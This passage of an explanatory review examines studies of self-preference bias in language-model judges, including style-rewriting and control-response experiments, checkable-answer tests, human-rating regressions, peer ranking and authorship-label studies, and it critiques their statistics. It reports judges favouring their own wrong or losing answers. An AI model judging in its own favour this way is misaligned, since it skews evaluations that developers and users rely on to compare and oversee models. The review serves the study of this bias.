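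Giving answers a shared style may not hide which model wrote them either. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of four post-trained models had written an answer. It was right for 96.3% of the original answers and 92.2% of those paraphrased by GPT-4o mini, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Paraphrasing therefore left a good deal of information about authorship in the text, though a judge without the classifier's training on 10,000 answers per model may notice far less of it.

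Pairing models from the same family also limited what the style experiment could find, because such models tend to write alike. Sun and colleagues' classifier could tell Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from the 72B version 83.4% of the time, compared with 97.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With pairs from different families, there would have been more stylistic difference for the rewriting to remove.

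### Training two models on the same data

Chen and colleagues next fine-tuned the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on UltraChat-200k, a collection of dialogues written by ChatGPT, using the same settings. They reasoned that shared data might lead the models to write similar answers and judge by similar standards. The table compares the tuned pair with the base models and with the Instruct versions released by their developers, Meta and Alibaba. Each cell gives the self-vote rate, the gold win rate and the resulting score. The paper's text mistakenly calls the base models "Instruct" when it reports their scores.

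| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 44.4%, 33.9%, +10.5 | 68.2%, 66.1%, +2.1 |
| Tuned on UltraChat | 45.8%, 43.7%, +2.1 | 57.4%, 56.3%, +1.1 |
| Developers' Instruct | 54.0%, 47.9%, +6.1 | 59.7%, 52.1%, +7.6 |

The fall in Llama's score from 10.5 to 2.1 has the same weakness as the style result. Llama's self-vote rate rose by 1.4 points, while its gold win rate rose by 9.8. If random disagreement with the panel produced the base model's score, the same error rate would produce a score of 4.1 after tuning, so most of the fall could have come from the closer match in quality.

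The comparison with the Instruct versions is more informative. Both pairs are fairly evenly matched, so random errors have little effect on either. The Instruct scores add up to 13.7 and the UltraChat scores to 3.2, a larger gap than sampling error would normally produce. The Instruct models therefore seem to favour their own answers, or features of them, more than the UltraChat models do.

A plausible reason is that training on the same data makes the models' answers more alike. When Sun and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on UltraChat, their classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Judges whose answers are this similar have few distinctive features to favour. This would reduce self-preference whether judges recognise their own writing or prefer a certain style, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

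The comparison also does not show that sharing the data made the difference, because the developers' post-training differed from the UltraChat tuning in its methods and in the amount and quality of its data. A better test would be to tune Llama and Qwen on different sets of dialogues of similar size and quality, then compare them with a pair tuned on the same set. Chen and colleagues tested only one pair of models on one training set. They interpret the remaining scores of 2.1 and 1.1 as self-preference that may have persisted from pre-training, but neither score is distinguishable from zero.

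A smaller complication is that one panel member, GPT-4o-mini, is related to the ChatGPT model that wrote UltraChat. *Preference Leakage* found that LLM judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model. Any such bias should largely cancel out here because both tuned models were trained on the same dialogues, unless one learned ChatGPT's style more thoroughly than the other.

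### Attention to a judge's own answers

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers gives every earlier word an attention weight, which determines how much information the layer draws from that word. Chen and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judge each other's answers and averaged the attention that each judge gave to each answer, layer by layer. Both judges gave more attention to the Instruct model's answers, possibly because these were better. But each judge gave its own answers more attention than the other judge gave them, and the researchers suggest that this contributes to self-preference.

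The finding is a correlation, since nobody changed the attention weights to test whether the verdicts would change. Familiar wording may separately cause a judge to attend more to its own answers and to prefer them. High attention also does not necessarily indicate approval, because a judge might focus on a sentence that contains a mistake.

The scores for this pair also fit the explanation poorly, because both judges gave extra attention to their own answers but only the base model has a high DBG score. A causal test would reduce a judge's attention to its own answer and record whether it votes for that answer less often. Repeating the test with another model's answer would show whether reducing attention makes any answer less likely to win.

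### What a cleaner style experiment would hold fixed

A cleaner experiment would change an answer's style while keeping its quality the same. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, came closer to this by using multiple-choice questions about long texts. Each answer had a choice and a short explanation, and the researchers kept only pairs in which one choice was right and the other wrong. Correctness depended on the choice rather than on a panel's verdict, so rewording an explanation could not change which answer was correct.

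Llama-3.3-70B, which was not one of the judges, replaced two words of the judge's own explanation with synonyms. Judges then became less likely to recognise their own answers and to prefer them when they were wrong. In a follow-up with four more judges, accuracy on these cases rose by about 3 to 7 points. Mahbub and Feng also showed the edited answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair. Those judges' verdicts changed much less, which suggests that the edits had not simply made the answers worse. Human raters compared 500 answers with their edited versions, without knowing which was which, and found no difference in quality.

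A more thorough change of style instead increased the judge's preference for its own wrong answers. In this test, the judge paraphrased its rival's answer so that both explanations were in the judge's own style. Mahbub and Feng suggest that once the styles match, a judge picks the answer it agrees with. The paraphrase may also have weakened the rival's explanation, since the human raters had checked only the synonym edits. Mahbub and Feng also swapped the explanations, so that each choice came with the other model's reasoning. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the rival's correct choice when their own explanation accompanied it, which is direct evidence that authorship or style can outweigh a judge's earlier opinion. Roytburg and colleagues later repeated the reading test with control responses, and only one of three judges still favoured its own wrong answers.

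*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that familiar style does not fully explain self-preference. Even among the texts least surprising to the judges, self-preference remained clear on coding tasks, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 means no self-preference). On medical questions, the ratio was only 1.03.

Open-ended prompts like AlpacaEval's have no answer key, so a rewriting experiment needs another way to account for unintended changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this problem in reward models, which score answers during training. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to change only the opening. It corrected the typos too, so comparing originals with rewrites made the reward model appear to give lower scores to reviews that opened with a vowel. The researchers then had GPT-4o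 rewrite the reviews again to restore the original kind of opening. Comparing the two rewrites removed the false effect, because both contained the same corrections. The method assumes that the rewriter makes similar unintended changes in both directions.

Applying this to the DBG score would mean having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite every answer in a shared style and then back in its author's style, guided by examples. Judges would compare the answers in both versions, and the analysis would keep only prompts on which the gold panel gave the same verdict for both. Outside judges would compare the same pairs to show how much any model's votes change with style. If a judge's rate of voting for its own answers still fell more in the shared style than the outside judges' rate of voting for those answers, the gold panel could not explain the difference. Separating the effect of style from that of authorship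 would require keeping the text fixed and changing only the author's name, as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) does.

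## Later tests with control responses and other measures

The DBG score cannot distinguish a judge that favours its own answers from one that makes ordinary mistakes about them. To address this, Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with control responses, including the DBG paper, for which they used the answers and panel verdicts that Chen and colleagues released. On AlpacaEval, the new test reverses the paper's finding about model size.

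### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg and colleagues first split the score by whether the judge's answer won or lost with the gold panel. Let w be the judge's gold win rate, u its average probability of voting for its own answer when that answer lost, and v the same probability when the answer won. Then:

DBG = (1 − w)·u − w·(1 − v)

The first term is unearned credit, the votes a judge gives to its own losing answers. The second is unrecognised merit, the votes it withholds from its own winning answers. A judge that votes by coin toss and has a gold win rate of 8.3% gets 45.9 points of unearned credit and 4.2 of unrecognised merit. Its score is 41.7, the same as Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's.

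A low score can still hide a good deal of unearned credit. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lost to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 39.8% of prompts and gave its losing answers an average probability of 22.3%, which makes 8.9 points of unearned credit. Its DBG score is only 2.6, so about 6.3 points of unrecognised merit must offset the rest. (The match is approximate, because Chen and colleagues counted winners and Roytburg and colleagues averaged probabilities.)

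Roytburg and colleagues argue that harmful self-preference can only appear in the unearned credit, u, so they test u alone. Because u is above zero for any judge that makes mistakes, it must be compared with a baseline.

### Replacing the judge's losing answer

The baseline comes from control responses. When a judge's answer to a prompt lost to a rival's, the researchers look for other models' answers to that prompt that also lost to the same rival. They ask the judge to compare each of these control responses with the rival's answer. The judge wrote neither, so it has no answer of its own to favour. The excess is the judge's probability of voting for its own answer minus its average probability of voting for the control responses.

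The table shows the AlpacaEval results as average probabilities in per cent. The control column is computed from the other two.

| Judge | Own losing answer | Control response | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 48.7 | 49.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 41.4 | 43.7 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.6 | 32.7 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 24.9 | 15.7 | +9.2 |
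| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 22.3 | 10.4 | +11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.1 | 32.3 | +6.8 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 43.5 | 20.6 | +22.9 |

Larger Qwen models vote less often for their own losing answers, but their votes for control responses fall faster. The 0.5B model votes for both at about the same rate, while the 32B model is more than twice as likely to vote for its own losing answer as for another model's. The 7B figures average over five rivals, whereas the other Qwen models were compared only with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Against that rival alone, the 7B model's vote rate is 3.3 points higher for its own losing answers than for control responses, which fits the trend.

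Roytburg and colleagues write that larger models' tendency to show more self-preference "persists" from earlier work, and they cite the DBG paper as an example. But the DBG paper reported that larger models show less self-preference. The two results are compatible, because the control removes the random errors that raise small models' DBG scores.

Size is not the only influence, since the 9B gemma model has the largest excess. Random error could not explain the high DBG scores of the evenly matched pair, gemma and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the control test supports that reading. When the two models judge each other's answers, the excess is 21.9 points for gemma and 14.8 for Llama. On the other two datasets, the researchers tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the excess was 9 to 12 points on TruthfulQA and 3 to 8 on translation.

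### What the 89.6% figure measures

Roytburg and colleagues' best-known result is that judging error accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. They calculated this by comparing a judge's votes for control responses with its votes for its own losing answers. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, the control accounts for 10.4 of the 22.3 points, or 47%. For the 0.5B model, it accounts for all of its points. The 89.6% is an average over all four reproduced studies. The averages on the DBG paper's datasets are lower, at 79% on AlpacaEval, 83% on translation and 68% on TruthfulQA.

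This differs from the share of the DBG score that is error. For example, two models could be equally good, and a judge could vote for losing control responses 25% of the time. If the judge votes for its own losing answers 35% of the time and against its own winning answers 15% of the time, its DBG score is 17.5 − 7.5 = 10. By Roytburg and colleagues' method, 25 of the 35 points, or 71%, are judging error. But none of the DBG score is error, because an unbiased judge with a 25% error rate would score zero here.

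In their lay summary on the conference website, Roytburg and colleagues call the 89.6% a share of "reported instances", which is a different quantity. In their count of experiments, 44% show no excess or a negative excess, and half lose statistical significance.

The researchers also compared the entropy of the judges' votes, a measure of how undecided a judge is. Judges that were undecided about their own losing answers were about as undecided about control responses, with a correlation of 0.85. They take this as a sign that uncertainty drives the votes. But a 30% vote and a 70% vote have the same entropy, so this measure could miss a shift towards the judge's own answer.

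### How well the controls match

A control response only has to have lost to the same rival as the judge's answer, so one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. Weak models lose on most prompts, so their answers qualify as controls far more often than those of strong models. A strong judge may therefore compare its own narrowly losing answers with much worse ones, and would be right to prefer its own. This mismatch would grow with the judge's ability and could produce some of the size trend.

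The gold panel also decides who lost on these datasets, and its errors push the result in the same direction. If the panel were wrong on a random 5% of items, about 8% of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's recorded losses would really be wins. For a control model with a gold win rate of 20%, the figure would be about 1%. Roytburg and colleagues report that each panel member agrees well with the majority, but the majority includes that member's own vote. They recommend human labels for future work.

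The researchers respond to the matching problem with robustness checks. Across judges and datasets, a judge's win rate correlates at 0.85 with the average win rate of its controls, and the two are usually close. Leaving out controls from the judge's own family or varying the number of controls per prompt changes the results little. The researchers also tried two stricter matching rules, but only on tasks with checkable answers. One kept controls that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the other kept the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy.

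Under the accuracy rule, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's excess falls from 11.6 to 3.9 points, with a standard error of 3.9, and the 72B model's falls from 12.8 to 7.9. Under the same-answer rule, the excess is 11.8 for the 32B model and 7.9 for the 72B model. The larger Qwen models still rank near the top under both rules, so the trend is not entirely due to weak controls, but its size is uncertain. Nobody has run these checks on AlpacaEval, where the DBG comparison matters most.

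The AlpacaEval p-values may also be too small. The paper lists 873 lost items for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which faced one rival on 500 prompts and lost about 200 of them. It therefore seems to count each lost prompt once per control response, even though comparisons on the same prompt are not independent.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Answers to maths problems, multiple-choice questions and coding tasks can be checked without a gold panel. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the DBG paper's, used all three. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models and could declare a tie. Most of their votes for their own answers were justified. For example, when only one of the two answers to a maths problem was correct, 97% of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's votes for its own answer were right.

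The team then looked at the cases where only the rival was right. On maths, the Qwen judges picked their own wrong answer 57.5% of the time at 3B, 71.0% at 32B and 86.2% at 72B. On general knowledge questions, the rate rose from 53.7% at 3B to 73.5% at 72B. The trend on code was weaker. But on AlpacaEval, the larger Qwen models voted for their losing answers less often. The results probably differ because a better judge can see that an answer is unhelpful, whereas a model that gets a maths problem wrong may repeat the mistake when it judges.

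The 86.2% average is fragile because it gives equal weight to all seven rivals. Against five of them, the judge picked its own wrong answer every time, but these were weaker models that were probably seldom right where a 72B model was wrong, so their rates probably rest on few cases. Against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, the rates were 53.3% and 50.0%.

Chen, Wei and colleagues used no control responses, so their rates reflect both self-preference and question difficulty. When Roytburg and colleagues added controls, self-preference still increased with model size on the knowledge questions. The excess rose from 2.8 points for the 3B Qwen model to 19.3 for the 72B model, and from −12.6 points for Llama-3.2-3B to 23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. On maths, the 72B Qwen model had an excess of 20.0 points, based on only 20 lost items, but all four Llama models were slightly below zero.

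The two teams also disagree about whether judges should reason before they vote. In Chen, Wei and colleagues' maths test, writing out the reasoning reduced Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's votes for its own wrong answers from 71.0% to 56.2%. With controls, the effect is inconsistent. Reasoning lowered that model's excess on knowledge questions from 17.1 to 10.3 points, but raised the 14B model's excess on maths from −2.8 to 18.4. Reasoning may help a judge assess all answers more accurately without reducing its preference for its own.

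### Four other designs

Other researchers have changed the measure of quality, the comparison or the material. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues replaced the gold panel with human ratings in *Play Favorites* (2025). The table compares their design with three from 2026.

| Study | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Does a judge rate its own answers above others that people rated equally? | Yes for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet; the reverse for Llama 3 8B |
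| Yang and colleagues | Does a judge pick its own answer over one of equal quality? | 8 of 20 models favour their own, 9 favour others' |
| Ansari and colleagues | Does a judge rank its own answer higher than other judges rank it? | Yes for all eight models |
| *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* | Does self-preference remain without any model-written text, and do authorship labels change scores? | No average self-preference; labels change scores |

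**Human ratings.** Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected 5,364 answers from nine models, had three trained annotators rate each one, and fitted a regression that predicts a judge's rating from the human rating. The regression lets judges differ in leniency and in how closely they follow the human ratings. An extra term, γ, measures how much higher a judge rates its own answers than the rest of the equation predicts, and another term does the same for answers from other models in its family. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families.

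The biases are small, but they are about as large as the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average ratings, so they could change the order of the top models. Noise in the human ratings could produce a bias of this size. If noise halves the regression's slope and a judge's answers are really 0.04 better than average, the regression attributes only 0.02 of that difference to quality and the other 0.02 to self-preference. The results were similar when ratings from LLM judges replaced the human ones, but those ratings contain noise too.

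Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer out of 10, and treated two answers as equal in quality if their scores differed by no more than 0.25. Human experts agreed with 79.8% of these classifications on a set of cases chosen to be close. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest bias, at +30.7 points.

Yang and colleagues say that subtracting their baseline, which comes from pairs of answers by other models, removes general preferences for style or length. But the baseline counts votes for one arbitrarily chosen answer in each pair, so it is half the rate at which the judge gives consistent verdicts. Subtracting it corrects for inconsistency but leaves those preferences in the score. A judge that likes long answers but writes short ones would score below zero, which might explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of −22.9.

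**Peer ranking.** Ansari and colleagues had eight LLM judges rank medical answers, including their own. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's win rate for its own answers implies that it ranked them at about 1.7 on average, while the others ranked them at about 4.7. Removing the scoring criteria left the average gap almost unchanged, at 1.26.

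The outside judges here are rivals and have their own biases. When each moves its own answer up, it pushes the other seven down, which widens everyone's gap. The effect is modest. If every judge moved its own answer up by 1.07 positions, the measured average gap would be 1.22. Comparisons between judges are also limited because no answer can rank above first. The others ranked Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0, so its gap of 0.97 is almost the largest it could have had. Random error would have moved those answers down, so it cannot explain the gap. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study cannot show whether the judges or their rivals ranked the judges' own answers more accurately.

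**Authorship labels.** *Self- and Other-Labels* used no model-written text. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, repeated this 30 times, and then scored all the selections on a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. The average advantage was 0.18 points after adjustment for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections. It fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Individual judges still differed widely, with some favouring their own selections and others marking them down.

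Like the peer ranking, this design compares a judge's opinion of its own work with other judges' opinions of the same work. The main difference is that a medical answer reflects its author's style, emphasis and beliefs, while a list of ready-made sentences reflects only its author's choices. This suggests that much of the medical judges' self-preference comes from what they wrote and how they wrote it, although the tasks and most of the models also differ.

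In a second experiment, the researchers told judges that a selection was "your own selection" or the work of another language model. Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second, and the true author made no detectable difference. Six judges raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered scores for those labelled as another model's. On research proposals, the same labels raised overall scores by 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores. But when Ansari and colleagues put model names on the medical answers, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. A judge may not connect a product name with itself, while "your own" is unambiguous.
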